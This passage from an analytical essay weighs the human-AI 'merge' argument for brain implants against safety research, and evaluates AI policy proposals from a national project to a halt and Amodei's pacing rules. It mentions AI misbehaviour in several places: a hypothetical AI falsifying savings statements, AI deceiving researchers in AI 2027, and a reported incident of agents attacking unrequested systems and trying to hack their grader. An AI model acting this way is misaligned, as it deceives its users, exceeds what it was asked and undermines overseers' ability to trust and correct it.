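Musk explained the plan in 2017, in interviews for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. He feared that a small group would monopolise AI or that an AI would "go rogue". In his view, people communicate with computers so slowly that a powerful AI would act independently of them, and the more separate it was, the more likely it would be to turn on them. He thought a fast enough connection would make the AI feel like part of the person. Billions of people, each with an AI extension, would then decide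 the future together. Fortune (2026) reports that in court in April 2026, Musk still gave Neuralink's goal as "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis", and said he wanted an outcome like *Star Trek*, not *Terminator*.

In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Altman argued that people and machines will fight if both want to be the dominant species, so they should become "one team". He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". His idea of merging is much broader than Musk's and includes everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot".

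Altman later co-founded Merge Labs. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) reports that the company raised $252 million in January 2026 from investors including OpenAI, which Altman runs. OpenAI said that brain-computer interfaces could give people "a more direct way to express intent", according to TechInformed. A company could believe this claim about convenience without expecting conflict between people and machines.

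The argument for merging as protection against AI has four steps:

1. AI will surpass human intelligence.
2. The main limit on people is how slowly their brains and computers exchange information.
3. Implants or similar devices can make this exchange much faster.
4. A faster exchange will keep people in control of AI, or give people and AI the same interests.

The claim that AI will surpass people is much easier to defend than it was in 2017, because some forecasters now think AI could beat top experts at nearly everything before 2028. But people who favour safety research, testing or a slowdown usually accept this claim too. It therefore supports doing something about AI, but the case for merging in particular has to rest on the other three steps of the argument.

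### Are slow fingers the problem?

According to Teslarati, Musk has compared typing, at 10 bits per second, with a computer's trillion bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister calculate the same figure for typing in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). An expert types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second.

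If slow fingers were the main limit, people should take in information much faster when they don't have to move. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister tested this idea with competition records. In one event, players study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. One record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> arrangements, so identifying one in that time means taking in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards took in about 18 bits per second. From these and other measurements, they estimate that human behaviour runs at roughly 10 bits per second, whether or not it involves much movement.

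Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the belief that the mind is racing ahead of the mouth and fingers. Because a person could have any of a thousand thoughts in the next second, they all seem to be present at once, but the person thinks them one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, so they suggest he use a telephone instead.

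According to MuskWiki's *Human–AI symbiosis*, Musk has also said that a person's output averages less than one bit per second over a whole day. One bit per second adds up to 86,400 bits a day, which an expert typist could produce in 2.4 hours. The average is low mainly because people spend most of the day sleeping, listening or doing something else, and an implant would not change that.

The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski have criticized the estimate of 10 bits per second, arguing that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). Their objection matters for someone who wants to move a robotic arm naturally, but less for telling an AI what to do, which is a deliberate task. Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western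 Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

Musk could make a more promising objection, that nobody has measured thought directly. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that existing estimates come from people using ordinary bodies and tools. It is still an open question whether a faster stream of plans or meanings exists inside the brain. The cube and card records are only indirect evidence against a much faster stream, because the players had to remember what they saw and reproduce it later.

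### How fast are the devices?

Brain-computer interfaces are still slower than speech, and mostly slower than typing. The table gives Zheng and Meister's figures for ordinary communication and for two experimental implants. The speech implant's rate is based on the same assumptions they use for typing, five characters per word and one bit per character. The last two rows come from *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, which tested a device that needs no surgery.

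| Activity or device | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 |
| Narrating English at 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Typing English at 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Implant that decodes intended speech at 62 words a minute | About 5 |
| Implant that decodes intended handwriting | 1.5 |
| Pointing with a mouse | 4.8–6.4 |
| Pointing with Brainfingers | 0.3–0.5 |

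The two figures for speech differ partly because researchers make different assumptions about how well a listener can guess what comes next. Pointing rates also depend on the test. Neuralink reported in 2024 that its first user had reached 8 bits per second with a cursor, compared with about 10 for its own engineers using a mouse.

These devices will probably improve, and an implant may soon match a mouse or keyboard. Musk hopes for far more, because he wants to raise the rate by "orders of magnitude". Jiang doubts that adding electrodes will achieve this. More electrodes can reduce errors and save effort, but the user still has to form an intention and confirm it. A word may be active in the brain because the user is about to say it, has just read it or has decided not to say it. A device that sends every such word will send some the user did not mean to say, but waiting for confirmation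 limits it to the user's own speed.

Some of Neuralink's plans would let people send information to AI models faster, but not receive it faster. The company's president, DJ Seo, has talked about addressing models "at the speed of thought" and hearing the answers through AirPods, according to Current Affairs' *Don’t Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull*.

An implant that made people a thousand times faster would still leave most of the gap that worries Musk. On his figures, a computer is 100 billion times faster than a typist, so people with the implant would still be 100 million times slower than the computer. When Wait But Why raised a similar concern, Musk conceded that the plan would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct".

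Making AI easier to follow might do more for human control than making people faster. *Leverage Laws* (2026) estimates that speech limits people's instructions to AI agents to about 20 bits per second, and that voice-to-text tools are already approaching this rate. But an agent can choose how to present its work, and a good diagram may convey far more than prose read in the same time. Zheng and Meister's numbers suggest that people would absorb only a little of what the diagram shows, but careful selection of what they absorb could still help them supervise an AI without surgery.

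### The medical case

People who cannot move or speak have good reasons to want an implant whether or not this argument is right. Neuralink's first user, Noland Arbaugh, was paralysed from the neck down in 2016 and used a computer by tapping a screen with a stick held in his mouth. In January 2024, surgeons gave him an implant so that he could move a cursor by thinking. Vance writes in *The Merge* that without the implant, Arbaugh could not use his hands to browse the web, send texts or play the video games he loves.

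For such a patient, a device that runs at 5 bits per second may be an enormous improvement, though it would be useless for keeping up with a superintelligent AI. The patient's alternatives are also different. Zheng and Meister note that most paralysed people can speak, so they could use voice commands for many of the same tasks without an operation. They add that patients with experimental retinal implants remained legally blind, and that some were left with abandoned hardware in their eyes when the manufacturers went out of business.

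In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle defends implants that handle much more data. He runs Paradromics, a company that makes them, so he has a stake in the question. He accepts that human behaviour runs at only about 10 to 50 bits per second, and he thinks this undermines the story that implants free the mind from a slow body. But he argues that people also care about experience and agency. Someone who has lost their sight may want to see their children's faces again, not just hear them described, and many people with paralysis would rather move a robotic arm themselves than tell a machine to pour them a beer.

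The press often combines the medical case with the grander one. *LIFE* magazine put Arbaugh on its cover in November 2026 under the title "The Merge" and asked whether he was a sign of a future in which humans and machines become one. Jiang cites analyses of news and social media that found that human enhancement is prominent in public accounts of these devices, and that Musk and Neuralink strongly influence what people discuss. This is good evidence that merging gets agenda attention, but it does not show how much of that attention comes from science-fiction imagery and how much from Musk's fame and money.

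### What if the AI has the wrong goals?

The weakest step in the argument is inferring safety from a faster connection. Suppose an AI manages someone's savings and has learned to make the reported balance as high as possible, so it falsifies the statements. A faster connection would let the owner tell it to stop sooner, but only once the owner had noticed the fraud, and the AI could use the same connection to send false figures faster.

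In principle, ordering an AI to stop takes only one bit of information, which a person can send in a tenth of a second at 10 bits per second. The hard parts are knowing when to give the order and making sure that the AI obeys. A faster link between brain and computer might help people know when to give the order, if it let them understand what the AI was doing, but it would not help make the AI obey.

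Musk argues that an AI merged with a person would not be a separate thing that could disobey. He says it would relate to the cortex, which does most of a person's conscious thinking, as the cortex relates to the limbic system, which produces hunger and fear. The cortex and limbic system constantly conflict, but a person experiences both as "me". However, they evolved together and die together, whereas an AI running in a distant data centre would survive its user. It would therefore not automatically share the user's interests, however close the connection felt.

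A bad AI could be more dangerous if people felt it was part of them. Wait But Why, which is sympathetic to Musk's plan, says that disagreeing with the AI would feel like an internal debate. It also warns that a hacker who could put information into a brain might change someone's vote without the person knowing. An AI with the wrong goals could do the same without hacking in, because it would already be connected to the brain.

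Altman's essay contains an example of this problem. He wrote that the merge had already begun, citing phones that "tell us what to do when" and social media feeds that "determine how we feel". He also wrote that he had become extremely addicted to the internet. If this is merging, it has brought people and machines closer without making the machines serve people's interests. His argument about conflict also assumes that AI will want to dominate. If developers can build AI that does not, there is no need to merge, and if they cannot, it is unclear why the AI would cooperate with people.

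The plan better addresses Musk's other worry, that a few people will monopolise AI. If billions of people each had a powerful AI, it would be harder for any one of them to control the rest. But this protection would come from distributing the AI, which people can do through phones and laptops. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk said these devices already form a digital layer on top of people's minds. An implant would add to this protection only if people without one could not make good use of their AI.

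### Time, reach and safety

Merging would also have to happen in time. In 2017 Musk thought people without disabilities would be able to use the technology in about 8 to 10 years, or roughly 2025 to 2027. MIT Technology Review called his timeline "patently unrealistic". It noted that NeuroPace, founded in 1997 to make an epilepsy implant, did not get approval until 2013, even though epilepsy is a serious illness for which brain surgery is common.

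In late November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin LINK, a trial for people with ALS, a disease that causes increasing paralysis. LINK is the company's first pivotal trial, the kind used to seek approval to sell a device. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that just over 30 people had taken part in the company's work so far and that the implant was still investigational. AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) says the trial will follow participants for 24 months after surgery. If the last participant receives an implant at the end of 2027, the follow-up will end in late 2029. Approval after that would cover severely paralysed patients, and healthy people would probably wait until well into the 2030s.

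Musk himself said in 2017 that people should not develop superintelligence "too far before" they could merge with it. On current forecasts, superintelligence will arrive well before merging is possible, which is roughly what he warned against. Advanced AI might speed up work on interfaces, and OpenAI has said it will help Merge Labs with AI models for science. But people would then be relying on very capable AI before merging with it, so the AI would already have to be safe.

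Reaching enough people would take longer still. To give implants to a billion people in ten years, surgeons and their robots would have to operate on about 274,000 people a day. Hypebeast reports that Merge Labs plans to start with medical uses and then sell to consumers, and that it plans to emphasise methods that need no implant. Those methods may avoid this difficulty, but the Brainfingers results show that at least one such device still needs much improvement.

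The table compares merging with three other answers to the same diagnosis.

| Answer | When it could be ready | Whom it would protect | Does AI have to be safe already? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging through implants | Probably the 2030s or later for healthy people | Mainly people with implants | Yes, at least the AI they merge with |
| Research on giving AI safe goals | Under way, but with no complete solution | Everyone, if all leading developers use it | No |
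| Outside testing of AI systems | Available now, with gaps | Everyone whom the tested systems could harm | No, though an AI might behave well only during tests |
| Slower development | As soon as the leading developers stop racing | Everyone, if rivals comply | No |

None of the alternatives is sure to work. Researchers may not find a way to give AI safe goals in time, tests can miss dangers, and a slowdown across several countries might need a treaty. But all three could begin to help before healthy people can get implants, and could protect people who never get one.

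Some supporters of merging have considered the alternatives. Musk told Wait But Why in 2015 that people should not build superintelligent AI at all, but he turned to other plans after his warnings had no effect. He told Axios that regulation was too slow for an "exponential threat". Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that strict limits on AI would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion, and predicts that the fusion of people and machines will be one of the breakthroughs that let humans keep their hold on the world. These are serious objections to regulation and strict limits, but much weaker ones to safety research, which does not require surveillance of the public. Musk's complaint about speed also applies to implants, which must pass through the same slow regulators.

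Supporters can also argue that merging is worth trying as one plan among several, even if it will probably fail. Suppose the claims about the bottleneck, the devices and control each have a 50% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, and the devices then have a 20% chance of arriving in time. The plan would then have a 2.5% chance of working, which could justify a large budget if the alternative were human extinction. But the same stakes also make safety research and testing more valuable, so a government with limited money would still have to compare how much each option reduces the danger per dollar. Private investors can keep funding implants in the meantime, and paralysed patients could benefit even if the plan for surviving AI fails.

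## Do plans for a national AI project or a worldwide halt follow from the dangers they describe?

While Musk turned to brain implants, others kept arguing about who should build superintelligent AI, how fast, and whether anyone should. Between November 2024 and November 2026, they produced a call for a crash programme funded by the US government, a call for a worldwide halt, a story in which the race to build AI ends badly, and a list of rules for AI companies. The writers all took seriously the prospect of AI that could match or surpass people at nearly every mental task, but their recommendations differed widely.

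### A Manhattan Project for AI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its annual report on 19 November 2024. According to MeriTalk, it made 32 recommendations, six of them about competition in emerging technology. The first was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, which the Commission defined as AI that equals or beats people in every kind of thinking. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give the project priority for supplies.

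The danger cited for a national AI project was that China might win the AI race. A journalist who covers the AI industry called the evidence for this "threadbare" in the Obsolete Newsletter. Even strong evidence would have shown only that the United States had a rival. The recommendation does not explain why a government programme would succeed sooner than the private companies already in the race, or consider whether limiting China's access to advanced chips would protect an American lead more cheaply.

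The Manhattan Project offers some evidence that a national AI project could succeed, since it produced a bomb in 1945, about three years after the US Army took charge. That gives the historical analogy an advantage over the science-fiction motifs in Slaughter's study of space policy, none of which gave officials any guide to the chances of success. But it is a single case, which people remember because it succeeded. The American "war on cancer" was also a national crash programme, and it did not end the disease. The physicists of the 1940s also knew what they were trying to build and could tell when they had built it, which is much harder with general intelligence. And their success gave the United States only four years without a nuclear rival, partly because Soviet spies had obtained details of the bomb. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are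 misdirecting AI policy.

The best-known objection to a national AI project concerns China's response. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that a project large enough to win the race would be too large to hide. They said a rival who expected to lose permanently would spy on it, hack it or, as a last resort, attack its data centres.

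Suppose the United States has a 60% chance of being first without the project. The project would raise this to 80% if China did nothing, but Chinese countermeasures would cut it to 40%. If China has a 50% chance of responding, the average is 60%, and the government has paid for the project without improving the country's chances. These figures are invented, but they show why a planner needs an estimate of China's response. The Commission's recommendation did not include one.

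Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang did compare strategies. They rejected leaving AI companies alone, agreeing on a moratorium, and racing for a monopoly. They preferred a form of deterrence in which each great power would threaten to sabotage any rival that tried to dominate the world through AI. They called it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, replacing one nuclear analogy with another. Their plan depends on governments recognising a bid for dominance in time and sabotaging it without starting a war. The Cold War is a limited guide to this, because a missile launch is much easier to recognise than progress inside a data centre.

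The recommendation attracted national coverage. The Washington Times (2024) opened its report with the "modern-day 'Manhattan Project'", and Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners about the plan three months after publication. This suggests that an image from the past can also attract attention. However, the Commission had ranked the proposal first, and reporters might have led with it under any name. Interest also had limits, since few people were trading on a prediction market about whether such a project would happen, according to a reader of the forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024).

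The Manhattan Project comparison has since spread further than the plan for a national AI project. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI, not to win a race to general intelligence. His order compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that in June 2026 Trump was open to the government owning part of the leading AI companies. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to lead American efforts, according to *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (Clark, 2026). But private companies are still building the most advanced models.

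### The case for stopping everywhere

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers train AI systems without being able to choose the goals those systems end up with. A superintelligent AI made this way, they say, would pursue goals that people never intended and would kill everyone as a side effect. They propose an international agreement to stop, under which governments would jointly monitor the most advanced computer chips, ban research that makes superintelligence easier to build, and enforce the ban by military means if all else failed.

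Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons for rejecting other remedies, although the title makes this look like an extreme bundled proposal, with a diagnosis that allows only one. They argue that a halt in one country would leave the rest free to continue. Safety research at AI companies won't be enough because the companies "are not approaching this problem in an effective and serious way", as their institute complains in a passage quoted by Oldenburg and Papyshev. More fundamentally, gradual improvement fails because engineers can test their methods only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, but the methods have to work on AI that is strong enough to do so. If they fail then, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

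This "one try" argument supports a halt by comparing it with other policies, and the comparison depends on whether engineers would get more than one try. Suppose AI will cause a loss of 100 if nobody acts. A halt would prevent only half of that loss, because some countries may cheat, and would itself cause a loss of 20, mostly from delayed benefits, so its net gain would be 30. Testing and correction would cause a loss of 2. It would prevent 80% of the loss from AI if dangerous faults appeared early enough to fix, but none of it if engineers got only one try.

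| Chance that there is only one try | Net gain from a halt | Net gain from testing and correction |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 56 − 2 = 54 |
| 60% | 30 | 32 − 2 = 30 |
| 90% | 30 | 8 − 2 = 6 |

On these figures, testing and a halt are equally good if the chance of having only one try is 60%, and a halt is better if the chance is higher. Someone who is certain of the one-try argument can therefore reject testing without being careless. The choice depends just as much on how well a halt would work. If so many countries cheated that it removed only a quarter of the loss, its net gain would be 5, and testing would be better unless the chance of only one try exceeded about 91%.

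### One try or many?

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate work, so a halt would threaten their business. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), they reply that most technologies develop in small steps, and that engineers made cars and aircraft safer by releasing successive versions and fixing what went wrong. They expect AI to pass through a long middle stage in which it can sometimes resist control but cannot take over the world. They say Microsoft is already in such a position, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't conquer anyone. They think people could survive the problems that appear during this stage and learn from them.

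Barnett and colleagues also object to the comparison with evolution, which Yudkowsky and Soares use to argue that training produces unpredictable desires. Natural selection can change a brain only through genes, which hold very little of what the animal later learns, whereas training adjusts every connection in an AI model directly. Barnett and colleagues think training is more like bringing up a child, whose values are often predictable from the surrounding culture.

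Barnett and colleagues also object to the book's use of stories. Nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself fiction, and one of the book's three parts is a story about an invented AI called Sable. To answer the objection that AI might improve slowly, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine dragons that grow up slowly and still burn their captors. Barnett and colleagues reply that since dragons don't exist, nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. In effect, they accuse Yudkowsky of relying on fictional evidence, which he himself had warned against. But a story can legitimately illustrate an argument that stands without it, and Barnett and colleagues use one this way too when they imagine generations of genetically enhanced people.

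The reply is strongest against the certainty in the book's title. Its demand for evidence from existing systems is less convincing because, according to the one-try argument, those systems cannot reveal the danger. A commenter on the article adds that an AI need not be alien to be dangerous, since a superintelligent person with selfish goals would be dangerous too.

Later events partly support each side. Barnett and colleagues wrote that people "rarely, if ever" caught AIs plotting to kill everyone. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says the incident hurt no one and did little economic damage, but that more capable agents with similar faults could have been catastrophic. The incident makes the book's concern about unintended goals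 look less speculative, but it is also the kind of survivable warning that Barnett and colleagues expected, provided that developers have time to act on it. Amodei reports that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, which would shorten the middle stage on which Barnett and colleagues' argument depends.

No government has adopted the halt. In early October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although the two countries had just agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, write that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, want a narrower halt that would stop all training of new models.

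### *AI 2027* and its two endings

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, an invented American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. China steals one of its models, and researchers find signs that the newest AI is deceiving them. A small committee then has to decide whether to keep racing. In one ending, the company races on, and within a few years the AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down and regains control of the technology, but a handful of people end up with enormous power.

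The story is unusual as a policy document because it gives a detailed diagnosis but recommends no remedy. The writers said they were trying to predict events and did not endorse the slower ending as a plan. A reader could easily miss this, since the ending depends on one choice and one of the options leads to extinction. The group later summarised its prediction as "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power", so it considered both endings bad.

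The story form of "AI 2027" probably helped it reach people who would not have read a technical forecast. In May 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked about a pause, Vance worried that China might not pause too. Evidently a reader can take a frightening story seriously without accepting the remedy its writers might have hoped for.

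Presenting the argument as a story with dozens of detailed steps invites the conjunction fallacy. But the writers had to say who would do what, and when, so a critic can attack a particular step and anyone can compare the story's dates with events. They also published the forecasts behind the plot separately. The two endings are a more serious limitation for policy, because they show only two of many possible choices.

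The group has since recommended a remedy in another scenario. *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, describes a world that delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and countries keep one another in check by being able to destroy each other's computing power. Supplements cover the plan's assumptions, how to detect secret projects, and how the plan compares with others.

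Eli Lifland, who worked on both scenarios, wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). If China seems determined to race regardless, he wants the companies to resume, but as slowly as they can without losing. This plan is as futuristic as the halt in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but it includes a fallback and a condition for using it.

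### Asking for brakes

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more modest request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI research, which they warned might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone.

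The letter asked for tools to slow AI development but did not ask anyone to use them yet. A person who thinks the danger has only a small chance of being real could sign it, because the tools would be worth having just in case. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), which appeared when the letter had slightly fewer signatures, described the request accurately. The next day, ABC11 ran a CNN report under the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which blurred the distinction between asking for the tools and asking for a slowdown.

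Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on 12 September. His first essay proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic countries and their companies agree on limits, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on 29 September that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

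### A plan in five parts

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, turned to legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines five principles for the most advanced, or "frontier", models:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training or using a new frontier model, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models.
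3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. Companies wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. The government controls the pace of the frontier as a whole, for example by blocking models whose abilities have outrun their safeguards.

Amodei's diagnosis is at least as dramatic as the others. In September he warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. But Congress could pass some of these measures and reject the rest, and a reader can judge each one separately, as Lifland does. He supports the first three, wants a longer wait, and would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research than have officials judge which models are safe enough. He thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid disputed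 judgements, but he agrees that the government should have the power to block models.

The fourth measure depends partly on the third. Without evaluators inside a company, officials could hardly tell whether it was respecting the wait, so a legislature that adopted the fourth measure without the third might gain very little from it.

Amodei also calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed this could be done safely. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. Models were then so weak that studying them for signs of deception would have been like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". A remedy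 that is useless at one time can therefore become valuable later, which a single comparison would not show.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, wants to restrain AI companies through product liability instead of a system of official approval, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Amodei answers that the country needs both, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Companies that obeyed the new rules would remain liable for careless harm, and states could pass stricter laws. Liability works poorly for the worst cases, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its entire value, and lawsuits begin only after the harm.

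### How much time would the wait buy?

Because Amodei specified the length of the wait, others could estimate its effect. Lifland and his colleagues used their model of AI progress to estimate how much two versions of the wait would delay two milestones. Their figures are medians and very uncertain. Anthropic has adopted the shorter version as an experiment.

| Wait before a new model can improve later ones | Delay to AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
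|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The delay to the later milestone is longer because a company would have to wait again after each major improvement. However, its researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime, so not all of the waiting time would be lost. Anthropic had also put off training its next model for six weeks. Lifland's group estimates that this pause delayed dangerous abilities by only two or three days, since other research continued.

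In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By Lifland's figures, the 60-to-90-day wait would provide less than half a year of extra time, even if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement. The other measures might add more, and Amodei would let regulators lengthen the wait substantially. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he considers an agreement with China necessary. He favours a pause, but his estimates are specific enough for supporters of the plan to dispute.

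The mathematician Olle Häggström makes the same criticism by comparing AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he says the 14-day wait amounts to slowing to 85 when the driver should stop. The comparison makes stopping seem obvious, but it leaves out the other cars. If the drivers behind would overtake and reach the edge first, stopping one car is not enough, which is why supporters of a halt want it to be worldwide.

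### Who gains from the rules?

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that large companies can afford the fixed costs of compliance, while the many small businesses that adapt models for their own use cannot. For example, compliance costs of $10 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but half of revenue for one that takes in $20 million.

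How far this objection applies depends on the definition of a frontier model. Amodei's proposals apply to frontier companies, and a law that exempted everyone else would spare most of the businesses Sacks mentions. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and alter. Extending the rules to those models would close a gap in safety but make Sacks's complaint more accurate.

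Anthropic has an obvious interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and asks whether the industry should police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. A slowdown could protect a leader from its rivals, but it would also let them catch up while the leader was kept from using its best model where it gives the greatest advantage.

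Self-interest is a good reason to check a proposal carefully, and perhaps to have somebody else draft the law, but it does not show that the measures would fail. Barnett and colleagues have a stake in opposing a halt, but their arguments still need an answer.

### Did the vivid plans get more attention?

Nobody seems to have counted coverage of these plans in a way that allows a fair comparison. Each plan attracted some notable attention, and each time there is an explanation unrelated to imagery.

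| Plan | Sign of attention | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | National coverage for one of 32 recommendations | The Commission ranked it first |
| Worldwide halt | A bestselling book | Yudkowsky was already well known |
| *AI 2027* | The vice-president read it | Its lead writer had worked at OpenAI |
| Amodei's September plan | The four biggest AI companies backed slower development within nine hours | Amodei runs one of them |

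The last of these signs, from Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggests that a plan can get noticed without a single cinematic remedy. Amodei's plan had several steps, and the most prominent was a form of inspection borrowed from banking. The November essay also drew replies within days from supporters, critics and a presidential adviser, though Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes its reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

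Attention has not led to legislation either. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump and Congress were in no hurry, and VandeHei and Allen found no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Congress may act differently once Democrats take control in January 2027.

Comparing parts of the same document gives better evidence about imagery, because the writer and date are the same for each part. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that, of Amodei's five measures, the waiting period got the headlines, including one from Reuters about a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Risk assessments, testing and evaluators got less notice, as insurance did in coverage of the European Parliament's robot resolution. Self-improving machines are familiar from science fiction, but the phrase "speed limit" comes from ordinary driving. Journalists may also have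 chosen the waiting period because it was the newest of the five ideas, and Parekh thought it the most novel part of the essay. Amodei calls the rule both a "speed limit" and a "waiting period", so it would be easy to test how much of the coverage was due to the name alone.

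## When is science fiction a good guide to policy?

A memorable name can get press coverage for a plan whether the plan is good or bad. Spaceguard, the search for asteroids that could hit the Earth, got its name from a novel. It is probably the best example of a science-fiction idea that a government adopted and that worked.

### Spaceguard

In Arthur C. Clarke's *Rendezvous with Rama* (1973), an asteroid devastates northern Italy in 2077, and the survivors set up Project Spaceguard to prevent another disaster. In 1992 a NASA committee's report, *The Spaceguard Survey*, proposed a real search for dangerous asteroids and credited Clarke with the name.

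Scientists knew about the danger long before Clarke's novel. In 1941 the astronomer Fletcher Watson published an estimate of how often asteroids hit the Earth. Interest grew around 1980, after spacecraft photographed craters on other planets and Luis Alvarez and colleagues proposed that an impact killed the dinosaurs. In *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, Chapman (1998) writes that "perhaps (or perhaps not)" novels such as Clarke's contributed to this interest. As an asteroid scientist who sat on the NASA committee, he was well placed to notice if they had.

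In 1989 an asteroid passed close to the Earth, and an association of aerospace engineers urged Congress to act. The next year Congress told NASA to work out how to find such asteroids much faster. NASA's committee concentrated on those more than a kilometre across, which could fill the upper atmosphere with dust and ruin harvests around the world. It estimated that about 2,000 crossed the Earth's path, that astronomers had found fewer than 10% of these, and that they hit the Earth less than once every 100,000 years on average. Six new telescopes could find more than 90% of them in about 20 years, for $50 million initially and roughly $10 million a year after that.

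The committee also considered radar, which could not reach far enough, and telescopes in orbit, which would cost more than the ground telescopes that could already do the job. It gave lower priority to smaller asteroids, which hit more often but did not threaten civilisation. It left deflection for later, because a large asteroid on a collision course would normally pass the Earth many times first and give decades of warning. Chapman thought it "certainly not worth" keeping defences ready on the launch pad, whereas a film would have started with them.

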